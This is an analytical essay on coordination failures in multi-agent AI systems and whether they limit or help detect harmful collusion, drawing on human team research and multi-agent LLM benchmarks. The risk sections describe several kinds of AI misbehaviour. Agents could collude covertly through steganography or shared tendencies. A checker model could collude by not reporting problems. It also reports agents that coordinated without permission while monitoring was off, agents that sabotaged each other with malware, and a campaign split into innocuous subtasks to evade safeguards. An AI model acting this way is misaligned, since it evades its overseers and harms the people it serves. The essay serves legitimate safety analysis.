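# Coordination Failures Among AI Agents: What They Imply for Risk and Detection

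## What is a coordination failure, and why might it bear on danger?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages. Companies have begun to put several agents on one job, and these groups often do worse than expected given their members' abilities. They duplicate work, overwrite each other's files and misread each other's plans. A coordination failure is a joint result worse than the members could have reached, caused by how their actions fit together rather than by any member's lack of skill. These failures matter for safety because two reassuring ideas are based on them: that a group of agents that coordinates badly cannot do much harm, and that a group that must communicate to act is easier to catch.

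Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, give an example from programming. Two agents start from the same program, which looks up prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, which stores recently looked-up prices, and changes the existing update function so that it also clears the old price from the cache. Agent B, which cannot see A's work, adds a function that updates many prices at once by writing straight to the database. Each change works on its own, and the standard tool merges the two without reporting a conflict. Then someone looks up a price, and the program returns 100 and stores it in the cache. A bulk update lowers the price to 80 in the database but does not clear the cache, so the next look-up still returns 100.

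Separate tests of each agent's work would have passed. A's cache works only if every price update clears the old entry, and B had no way of knowing that. One agent doing both jobs would probably have noticed the problem.

Merging tools miss this sort of bug because they compare lines of text. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a textual conflict, the tool cannot work out how to combine the lines and stops. In a build conflict, the lines combine but the program will not compile. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but the two changes rest on contradictory assumptions. The stale price is a semantic conflict. The underlying problem is interference, which means one member's actions undo, block or corrupt another's. *RefFilter* (2025) gives a more exact definition for software, in which two changes interfere when the merged program does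 not preserve the behaviour that either change established by itself, or the original behaviour that neither change touched. Xia and colleagues measure interference by counting the tests that pass with each change alone and fail only when the changes are combined.

A and B never exchange a message, but they still form a multi-agent system, which is two or more agents that act in a shared environment or exchange messages. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file that both can write to. An operator can also build such a system from many instances of one agent, each with its own context. Often an orchestrator, which is itself an agent or a program, assigns work to the other agents and combines their results. The main thing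 it determines is task allocation, or which agent does which part. Giving the cache to A and bulk updates to B looks sensible, but it splits dependent work between them.

Coordination loss is the gap between what a group achieves and what it, or a single agent with all the information, could achieve. Researchers often measure it against a solo baseline, the score of one agent given the whole task. For instance, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assigns two agents separate features that touch overlapping code and compares them with one agent that builds both.

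### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A and B had no conflicting goals, but some groups of agents that fail do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to reach it. Sharing an objective means that the agents succeed or fail together, so two agents that each want the same prize for themselves do not qualify. To illustrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but when the two models responded to the same road scenes, they failed to clear a path in 31 of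 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

Conflict arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, to mean any outcome where a different outcome would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. War and overfishing both count. A trivial example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This is convenient for the user but becomes a nuisance when everyone's assistant does it.

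In collusion, agents succeed in cooperating when people don't want them to. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to keep prices high at drivers' expense. Collusion usually also means cooperating in secret, though it is debatable whether the definition should require secrecy. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, leans towards requiring it for safety research, because humans are still more powerful than AI systems and the most frightening kinds of unwanted coordination would therefore have to stay hidden.

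Miscoordination and conflict are both coordination failures because they leave the agents with less than they could have had. Collusion is successful coordination against the interests of the people the agents serve or of third parties. The question about danger is therefore whether agents that tried to collude would miscoordinate and spoil their plan.

### The limit argument

The claim that coordination failures cap the harm a group of agents can do needs several steps.

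1. Some harms are too big for one agent, so a group would have to bring them about.
2. Serious harm of this kind needs close teamwork: the members' parts depend on one another, and a bad fit in one place spoils the whole.
3. Agents fit their actions together badly on work like that.
4. They would do no better when working against people than when working for them.
5. Therefore a group of agents can do less harm than its members' abilities suggest.

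The argument depends most on the claim that serious harm needs close teamwork, but many group tasks don't need it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes two jobs that the company gave to groups of its Claude models. In one, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, where an agent that misses a flaw does not damage the others' work. In the other, agents built a computer game together, so each agent's code had to work with everyone else's. Anthropic found coordination much harder when agents depended on each other. If a dangerous project resembles the search for flaws, with many agents working separately, coordination failures would barely hinder it.

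Real attacks may fall somewhere in between. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson thinks attacks benefit more from coordination than a flaw search does, because attackers have to act before defenders respond and because one agent can tell another what to look for. That supports the premise, but a planner can also reduce the need for teamwork by dividing the job into self-contained pieces. Anderson describes a hacking group that did this in a cyber espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and then had other Claude agents carry them out. Agents working this way hardly need to understand each other or even the plan.

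In the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, the questioner doubts that AI systems will be especially good at coordinating, but accepts that humans could be disempowered without such coordination.

Even if every premise of the argument holds, it shows only that coordination failures make a group less dangerous than its combined abilities would suggest. A group that wastes half its effort can still do damage with the other half, and a stronger group that wastes the same share might do more. How much safety these failures provide therefore depends on how large the group's combined abilities are.

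### The detection argument

The other reassuring idea is that a harmful group is easier to detect because its members have to coordinate. This would be true even if they coordinated well.

1. Agents that act together have to exchange information.
2. The exchange leaves traces, such as messages, shared files and logs.
3. Someone reads those traces, understands them, and does so in time to act.
4. Therefore a harmful group is easier to detect than a single agent doing the same harm.

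Detection here depends on someone reading the agents' records, which are extensive. Reid and colleagues define a trace as the record of an agent's inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool use and observations. The trace of a whole system also includes the messages between agents. The same study describes how review fails. Agents can act faster than reviewers can follow, and reviewers start to trust the system or approve one request after another without scrutiny. The information is also spread across many agents' contexts, so no single record is complete. Sometimes nobody is monitoring the agents at all. OpenAI had switched off monitoring in the tests that led to the July 2026 incident, in which about 1,200 of its agents coordinated without permission, and according to Anderson, it cleared the agents' message board without detecting it.

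The premise about exchanging information is also weaker than it seems. Two agents' choices can match because a message passed between them, but Hammond and colleagues point out that a common cause can produce the same match. Two copies of one model, for example, share nearly everything that shapes their choices. Rival sellers can keep prices high by watching each other's prices, which leaves no private message for an investigator to find. Agents that do send messages might hide them inside innocent-looking text, a technique called steganography.

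The two arguments can therefore fail together or separately, depending on how agents improve. If agents coordinate better by talking more, the limit argument weakens but the detection argument does not, because there are more messages to examine. If they coordinate better because they can predict each other and need to talk less, both arguments weaken. Hammond and colleagues suggest that models derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, which would be the second, worse case.

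### Two rival claims

One objection to taking comfort from coordination failures is that they will fade. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to decline as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Coordination is almost trivial for agents that want exactly the same thing, because one can announce what it will do, the rest can adapt, and none has a reason to lie or deviate. Exceptions remain where decisions must be made in a split second or where sending messages takes too many resources. Conflict and collusion, however, may get worse as models become more capable, because those problems come from what the agents want. This weakens the limit argument, since agents would become less likely to bungle a plot while keeping any motive they had for plotting.

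Anthropic's researchers are more guarded. They see no evidence that the failures are permanent or that they will go away on their own, and they argue that greater intelligence alone does not produce coordination. Developers can train for it, but Anderson worries that an agent that has learned to fit in smoothly with others may also go along with them when it should not.

The other rival claim is that the failures are themselves dangerous. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives the hypothetical example of agents that miscoordinate while running a laboratory experiment on dangerous pathogens. They could cause harm without any of them intending it. Conflict can also cause damage when no agent intends harm at first. When Anthropic told three agents to move the same program into three different programming languages, without telling them about each other, they took one another for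 saboteurs and responded with sabotage of their own, including malicious software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) state the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*: "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". If that is right, the limit argument is wrong to treat coordination failures as a protection, because they are a hazard.

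These two claims are in slight tension, since failures that fade will also stop causing accidents. Both could still be true at different times, if accidents are the bigger worry while agents coordinate badly and collusion is the bigger worry afterwards. They could also apply to different problems, if miscoordination fades and conflict does not.

### Shared work and covert work

Most evidence on how badly agents coordinate comes from open, authorised shared work, such as building software. The argument that poor coordination limits the danger depends on this evidence carrying over to covert work, but there are reasons to think agents could coordinate either better or worse there.

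Covert work should be harder for agents in some ways. On an authorised job, they can have a common forum, a shared store of code and a person to ask. Agents with something to hide must disguise these aids or do without them. They also lose feedback, since they may be unable to rehearse a covert plan. On an authorised job, running tests on the merged program would expose the stale price from the opening example, and Reid and colleagues explain that agents do well at software partly because a computer can check the result and errors surface quickly. Finally, a user gives agents on a shared job their goal, whereas colluding agents have to arrive at a common goal and have some reason to think that the others hold it.

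On the other hand, the covert task may be far simpler. A working program needs all its parts to work, while stealing data may take only one success in many attempts. Some collusion requires no action at all. Many AI safety proposals have one model check another, and the checker could collude with the model under review just by not reporting problems.

Similarity between agents can also hurt coordination on some tasks and help it on others. Anthropic observes that agents with the same underlying model and a similar context tend to act alike. On shared work, this causes collisions when two agents pick the same file name and one overwrites the other's file. Agents that could not talk openly might use the same tendency to find each other, because each would look for a hidden file under the name it would have chosen itself. A group could therefore be poor at building software together but good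 at making contact in secret.

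## What do human teams lose by working together?

Researchers were measuring coordination losses in groups of people long before anyone put two AI agents on one job. Much of that work builds on an account that the psychologist Ivan Steiner gave in 1972. A group has a potential output, which depends on what the task demands and what the members can do. Its actual output usually falls short, and Steiner called the shortfall process loss:

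actual output = potential output − process loss

Team members may try less hard than they would alone (lost motivation), or they may try just as hard but fit their efforts together badly (lost coordination). Only lost coordination counts as a coordination failure. Both look the same in a group's total output, so separating them takes a cleverly designed experiment.

### Pulling a rope

In Ringelmann's classic tug-of-war study, workers pulled a rope as hard as they could, alone or with one, two or seven others, while a gauge measured the force (Latane et al., 1979). Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, could find the results only in a short summary published in 1927. Compared with a person pulling alone, the average member pulled 93% as hard in a pair, 85% as hard in a group of three and 49% as hard in a group of eight. Eight people together therefore pulled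 about as hard as four people pulling separately. Steiner attributed this loss mainly to coordination problems, because each extra person adds more efforts to synchronise.

Ingham and colleagues first repeated the study with 102 male students in groups of six. Average effort fell to 91% in pairs and 82% in threes, then levelled off at 78% in sixes. Next they tested 36 students one at a time. Each wore a blindfold and stood at the front of the rope, with up to five supposed teammates behind him. The teammates worked for the experimenters and only pretended to pull, swaying the rope an inch or two and making sounds of exertion. None of the students realized this.

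Students who were actually pulling alone could not lose force to bad timing, yet their pull still dropped to 85% when they believed they had two teammates and 86% when they believed they had five. The difference between the two studies' results puts coordination loss at about 3 percentage points in groups of three and 8 in groups of six. Lost motivation accounts for the rest of the drop.

That subtraction is rough, since the procedures differed slightly. Coordination was also unusually easy in this experiment, because footrests stopped the students slipping, the rope stayed level and an experimenter told everyone when to pull. Ringelmann's groups probably had more trouble coordinating. But a fall in output per head does not by itself show that a group coordinates badly. Ingham and colleagues suggest that the students eased off because nobody could tell how hard any one of them was pulling,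 or because they never learned their scores.

### Counting the channels

Programming requires a great deal of communication, unlike pulling a rope, which requires almost none. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1974) explains what teams lose to that communication. Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an IBM operating system that more than 1,000 people worked on at the project's peak.

*The Mythical Man-Month* argues that people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't need to communicate, as in reaping wheat. Other jobs require extra work for training and communication. Each newcomer has to learn the project, so training grows in proportion to the number of workers. If every part of the work also has to fit every other part, each pair of workers needs a communication channel, and n workers need n(n − 1)/2 of them. Growing a team from 5 people to 50 therefore raises the number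 of channels from 10 to 1,225.

This is part of the reasoning behind Brooks's Law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." Suppose three people have four months for a job, and the first month's work takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends a month training them, which uses up three unplanned person-months. Someone also has to divide the work again, five ways instead of three, and some finished work is lost. When the training ends, more than seven person-months of work remain for five people with one month left.

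The formula counts possible channels, but a sensible group does not use them all. Brooks thinks the purpose of organisation is to reduce the communication a group needs. If the 50 people form ten teams of five, each with a leader, and only the leaders talk across teams, there are 10 channels within each team and 45 among the leaders. The total is 100 plus 45, or 145, instead of 1,225. A strict hierarchy, in which everyone talks only to their boss and subordinates, needs 49.

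Brooks liked a version of this proposed by the programmer Harlan Mills. One programmer, the "surgeon", designs and writes a piece of the program, and about nine others help by testing, editing, keeping records and building tools. A project of 200 people then has to coordinate only 20 surgeons, who have 190 channels of communication among them, compared with 19,900 among all 200 people.

Another way to reduce communication is to divide the work into modules that depend less on one another. David Parnas, a computer scientist, proposed that programmers should see only the interfaces of other people's modules (what goes in and what comes out), not the internal details. On OS/360, by contrast, every programmer received the full project documentation. Within six months each copy was about five feet thick, with about 150 pages of changes a day. Brooks called relying on perfectly defined interfaces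 a recipe for disaster, but conceded in the 1995 edition that Parnas had been right.

Both methods can fail when the dependencies in the work don't follow the lines on the chart. Brooks describes a programmer who lets a function run more slowly because programs rarely use it, while a colleague is designing a major component that relies on that function being fast. The stale price in the caching example is the same kind of failure. Brooks calls the tree a barely passable approximation to the network of people who need to talk, which is why companies add committees and task forces.

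Dividing up the wrong job can also take more time than it saves. Brooks had to choose who would write the specifications for OS/360. Ten architects said they needed ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. A manager with 150 programmers promised to finish on time, so Brooks gave them the job. They finished three months late, no sooner than the architects had said they would, and Brooks estimated that the incoherent design added a year to debugging.

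### Facts that only one member holds

A group can talk and still not use what its members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad, so A was the best choice for anyone who knew all the points.

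In some groups, every member read all the information about A and B. In others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, a different two for each member. In one version of the split, everyone read B's four good points but only one of B's four bad ones. B therefore looked better to each member, even though the four of them together held the full case for A. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus had warned the students that their information might differ from their teammates'.

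When everyone had all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18% of 38 groups when the facts were split among members. If anything, discussion made things worse. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards.

Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance, because all four would have to omit it for it to be missed (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the candidate they already prefer. In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner had started with the most support or tied for the most.

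In a second split version, Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that some members leaned towards B and others towards C. They expected the disagreement to bring out the case for A, but only 12% of those groups chose A.

Later work points to the same bottleneck. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. Decision quality depended only on how much the group discussed information that just one member had at the start. Talking more therefore does not help a group much if its members go over what they all already know.

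### Games with a weakest link

Even people who have all the facts and want the same outcome can fail, if they are unsure what the others will do. Economists study this with the minimum-effort game. Every player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In the version that Weber (2006) used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, the pay in dollars is:

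pay = 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone picked) − 0.10 × (own number)

If everyone picks 7, each player earns $0.90. If everyone picks 1, each earns $0.30. A player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 loses $0.30. The players have no conflict of interest, because nobody can gain by picking a lower number when everyone else picks 7. But picking 7 is risky because it relies on every other member, while picking 1 is safe.

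The game dates from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Twelve of their 14 fixed pairs reached the best outcome. In all seven of their groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice was 1 in every round after the third. Weber collected results from several such experiments, and these are the lowest choices in the fifth round:

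| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 to 16 | 14 | 0% | 100% |

Larger groups do worse because one cautious player lowers the result for everyone. If each player independently has a 90% chance of picking 7, a pair succeeds 81% of the time and a group of 15 only 21% of the time. After one bad round, the other players lower their choices too.

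Weber suspected that starting small helps large firms coordinate. Five control groups began with 12 people, and the lowest choice in all five fell to 1. Other groups began with two people, who usually settled on 7, and then grew to 12, almost always by one person at a time. In nine of these groups, newcomers saw the lowest choice from every earlier round. Three of the nine were still at 7 when they reached 12 people, three were at 3, 4 or 5, and three had fallen to 1. In three further groups, newcomers did not see the history, and all three had fallen to 1 by the time they had eight members.

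Slow growth worked only when newcomers knew what the group had done before and everyone knew that they knew. Even then it failed a third of the time, and 12 grown groups is a small sample. In a related experiment, Weber let four participants manage groups and choose how fast they grew. All four grew their groups too fast, and coordination dropped. Two started again more slowly and got 12 people to cooperate at 6 and 7.

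### When teams gain

The picture so far is gloomy partly because Steiner's equation assumes that a group can at best match its potential. A social psychology text from Lumen Learning adds a term for process gain, which is whatever members achieve together that they would not have achieved separately. There is decent evidence that the equation needs this term.

In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) gave 47 teams of 1 to 32 people an hour to map typhoon damage in the Philippines from 1,567 tweets. Members had to find the relevant tweets, record each event, locate it and check one another's entries. They shared a map and a table of events and could open chat rooms, but nobody told them how to organise.

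People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they moved to easier and less productive subtasks. But they also collaborated more as teams got bigger, and in the largest teams this outweighed the lost effort, so those teams did better than the same number of people working independently. Those teams also performed about as well as the volunteers who had processed the same tweets during the real emergency. Only four teams had 32 members, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the experiment does show that a group can have process losses and still outperform people working independently.

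Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, varied the task rather than the team. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms, trying to satisfy the students' preferences without breaking any rules. They worked first alone and then in teams whose members could chat and move students at the same time, according to *Empirica*, which describes the experiment's software. Complexity here means the number of components in a task and the dependencies between them, according to the Computational Social Science Lab, where some of the researchers work. On complex versions, but not on simple ones, the teams were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one.

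This seems to contradict Brooks, who argued that interdependence makes work hard to share. The difference is probably in how the groups divided the work. Members of a room-assignment team worked on the same assignment in real time, so anyone on the team could see a bad move and fix it. On OS/360, hundreds of people worked on separate pieces, and a mismatch might go unnoticed until someone tested the whole system. Extra people can help more on a harder problem, but only if they can see enough of each other's work.

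How well a group does also depends largely on how its members' contributions combine. In a tug-of-war they add up, so a group can waste half its strength and still beat any individual. In the minimum-effort game the worst contribution sets the result for everyone, so adding members mostly hurts. In a search for flaws, like the one Anthropic gave to 45 agents, one success counts even if everyone else fails. The way work is organised can change how contributions combine. Splitting a job into independent modules makes them more additive, while a badly designed interface lets one person's mistake affect everyone's work.

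Whether a team is the better choice also depends on the goal. MIT Sloan reports that Almaatouq advises managers to give a complex problem to a group if they want a workable solution in the least time, and to give a simple problem to people working independently. A manager who cared about cost per solution, or about getting the best possible answer, might choose differently.

### Which losses would agents share?

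Some causes of human process loss should matter less for AI agents. Agents don't get physically tired, and they have no obvious reason to work less hard because others are working, although training could conceivably produce habits that look like loafing. Lost motivation explained most of the drop in the rope experiments, so output per person in human teams is a poor guide to how much a group of agents would lose.

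Communication also takes less time for AI agents. An agent can read 150 pages of changes far faster than a programmer on OS/360 could file them, and an operator can give a new agent the same briefing as the rest without taking anyone off the job for a month. But if 50 agents each message all the others, every agent has 49 messages to read, and each one requires processing and takes up part of the limited amount of text the agent can consider at once.

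Hidden profiles are a mixed case. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list information overload and biased recall among the reasons that people fail on them. An agent with all its facts in front of it may suffer less from forgetting. It can still fail to mention the one fact that nobody else has, and a fact that four members hold still has four chances of coming up, whether the members are students or language models. (Researchers have since given such tasks to agents too.)

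AI agents still face partial information and interdependent work, because these depend on the job and on who can see what. The channel formula counts pairs of parts that have to fit together, so the number is the same whether people or AI agents make them. The weakest-link problem would also carry over wherever one agent's error spoils the whole and the others cannot predict what that agent will do.

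None of the groups in these experiments had to hide from anyone, and the remedies that worked for them relied on openness: a shared map, a common table of events, and a full history for newcomers. Agents working covertly would find these hard to maintain.

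## How much do AI agents lose by working together?

Two large controlled studies have compared teams of AI agents with agents working alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found that teams performed between 81% better and 70% worse than a single agent, depending on the task. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two copies of a model half the information each, and the pair usually did worse than one copy that had all of it.

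### Five ways to organise the same job

Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools constant and changed only the model and the way the agents were organised. They compared five architectures:

- **Single agent.** One agent does everything and has the whole history in front of it.
- **Independent.** Three agents work in parallel without talking, and their answers go into one pile that nobody checks.
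- **Centralised.** An orchestrator hands out work to three agents, checks what comes back and combines it.
- **Decentralised.** Three agents debate with one another for three rounds and try to agree.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was retired before it could be tested on the last two, which left 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark. The table gives the average score of a single agent, then the relative change for the best and worst types of team.

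| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Junior analyst's questions | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across web pages | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
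| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The best finance teams raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, while the worst PlanCraft teams lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was only −0.3% because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

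A question about a company merger divides naturally among agents, because one can read the news, another can read the company's official filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft doesn't divide this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team split the task among three agents, but only the one assigned to craft had real work to do. The other two were assigned to research the recipe and to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

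The finance and PlanCraft benchmarks differed in how much each step depended on the one before. Difficulty does not explain the contrast in performance, because Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks nearly the same complexity score (0.41 for finance and 0.42 for PlanCraft). Brooks made the same distinction about dependence between steps when he compared reaping wheat with writing software.

Teams also needed more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns. Independent teams needed 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly with the number of agents to the power 1.7, which is close to the square in Brooks's formula for communication channels. The curve gives about 157 turns for a team of ten, but this is an extrapolation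 from much smaller teams.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues also built a statistical model to predict how well a given architecture would do. Its best-known result is a threshold: once a single agent scores about 45% on a task, adding agents stops paying. The threshold comes from two coefficients. In standardised units, the estimated effect of adding agents is

effect = 0.040 − 0.236 × (single-agent score)

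This reaches zero at 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which is slightly above the average single-agent score and converts back to roughly 45%. The intuition is that a good solo agent leaves a team little room for improvement, while coordination still takes effort.

Tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench give this some direct support, as the threshold gave the right answer in 15 of 16. For instance, GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the software bugs alone and 35% as a centralised team, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 70% to 55%. But each of these scores comes from only 20 tasks, so its margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

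I would not put much weight on the exact number, and neither should an engineer.

In the table above, decentralised teams still gained on WorkBench, which lies well above the threshold, while centralised teams lost badly on Terminal-Bench, which lies below it. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also shaky. The coefficient of −0.236 is significant on an ordinary test (p = 0.004), but not on one that allows for results from the same benchmark resembling each other (p = 0.105). The stricter test does support a simpler finding, that teams do well on tasks that one agent does well. Kim and colleagues treat this as support for the threshold, but by itself it doesn't show that extra agents stop helping. In the *Nature Machine Intelligence* version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the threshold a "practical selection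 rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

The statistical model's overall fit is modest. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, January 2026), a blog post about an earlier version of the study with four benchmarks, reported 0.513, so the fit fell when the study grew to six. A simpler model that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add very little. The full model correctly predicts the best architecture in 87% of held-out cases from the same six benchmarks. That helps someone choosing a design for a familiar kind of task, but it is weak evidence about how a group would do at an unfamiliar one.

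### Errors that nobody checks

The study's most quoted figure is probably error amplification, which Kim and Liu describe as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. It was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised ones. They say the orchestrator catches errors on the way.

Kim and colleagues define the 17-fold figure as the extra work that coordination failures cause, estimated from the agents' records. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often, not 17 times.

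Central checking still seems to help. Centralised teams overlooked facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But adding more channels on top of an orchestrator, as hybrid teams do, led to more misread messages, clashing assignments and agents working from out-of-date information. These problems affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralised ones.

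### The collaboration tax

Most of these teams were free to divide the work as they liked. Sun and colleagues wanted to know what happens when agents have no choice but to rely on each other, so they split the information needed for each task between two copies of the same model. They define the collaboration tax as:

tax = score of one agent with all the information − score of two copies with half each

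On path-finding puzzles, for example, models averaged 0.748 out of 1 alone and 0.426 in pairs. Pairing lowered the average score by 0.322, or 43%.

The 32 tasks fall into three families. In a typical spatial task, both copies have a map of the same maze, each with about half of the squares hidden. In a relational task, each copy might know half of the parent-child links in a family tree and have to answer questions about distant relatives. In a constraint task, each might know when half of the participants are free and have to schedule meetings for all of them. Sun and colleagues chose puzzles that one agent could usually solve with all the information, but that could not be solved with either half alone. They ran each one 50 times with each of 11 models and let the pairs talk for up to 50 exchanges.

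| Task family | One agent, full information | One agent, both halves | Two copies, half each | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.748 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.322 |
| Relational | 0.897 | 0.869 | 0.697 | 0.200 |
| Constraint | 0.867 | 0.841 | 0.738 | 0.129 |

All 11 models lost most on spatial tasks and least on constraint tasks. This may be partly because a wrong step early in a path spoils every step after it, while a mistake about one relative makes only one answer wrong. That can't be the full explanation, because one bad assignment in a schedule can also upset the others, and scheduling is a constraint task.

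The column for one agent with both halves comes from a control in which a single agent received the same two partial descriptions that a pair would get and had to merge them by itself. It lost only 0.026 to 0.049 compared with an agent that had the finished picture. The other 80% to 86% of the pair's loss appeared only when two agents had to merge the descriptions by conversation. This is strong evidence of a coordination failure, since the models could solve the puzzles on their own.

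Weaker models lost around half of their solo score, while stronger ones lost much less. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.932 together, against 0.994 for one copy alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint tasks. The link between higher capability and smaller losses may not hold for every kind of teamwork. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), Yadav, Black and Sourbut tested whether agents help each other when they lose nothing by helping, and found that capability did not predict cooperation across their eight models.

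### Where the conversations go wrong

To find out why pairs failed, Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations and grouped them by what had gone wrong. They arrived at four stages:

1. **Grounding.** An agent states something that neither half of the information supports. On a street map, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed walls with the rows and columns swapped. Its partner never questioned the list, and the mistake carried over into the route they agreed on.
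2. **Querying.** The agents don't ask for facts they lack. Two copies of GPT-4o mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle, never asked each other anything, and filled in 1 of 12 cells correctly.
3. **Integration.** The agents never put the two halves together. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on their first step through a maze and then ended the conversation.
4. **Re-derivation.** Nobody reworks the answer before accepting it. One agent drew a combined map with a wall on a certain square, proposed a route straight through that square, and finished before its partner could object.

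A language model then judged every conversation on each of the four stages. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of four human experts on a sample of 100, though less well on re-derivation. Two-thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages. About 13% passed all four but still failed, so the four stages don't account for every failure.

The querying failures resemble what Stasser and Titus saw in student groups, even though the agents had their clues in front of them.

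Sun and colleagues next tried to narrow the gap without retraining by adding four instructions to the prompt: cite a source for every claim, ask the partner a specific question early on, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have the partner redo the work before finishing. These instructions closed 38% of the gap overall (95% confidence interval about 24% to 52%), with 27% closed on spatial tasks, 41% on relational tasks and 52% on constraint tasks. Conversations also got shorter, from 18.2 turns to 15.9, although individual messages got longer.

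A few sentences of advice can't make a model more capable, so a good part of the loss must come from poor communication habits. Losses measured with an ordinary prompt therefore overstate what the same agents would lose with better instructions. But more than half of the gap remained even when the instructions targeted the known failures.

### What makes a comparison fair?

A team of five agents makes at least five attempts at a problem. If it beats one agent that made one attempt, the extra attempts may explain the gain, rather than anything the agents told each other. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues. A single attempt scored 67.0% on average, five agents that debated scored 71.5%, and five separate attempts followed by a majority vote, with no discussion, scored 74.7%.

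This is a common problem. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single attempt and a result from repeated attempts was also available. In 53 of them, the team's lead disappeared against the repeated attempts. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the share of lost leads across the field could well be lower.

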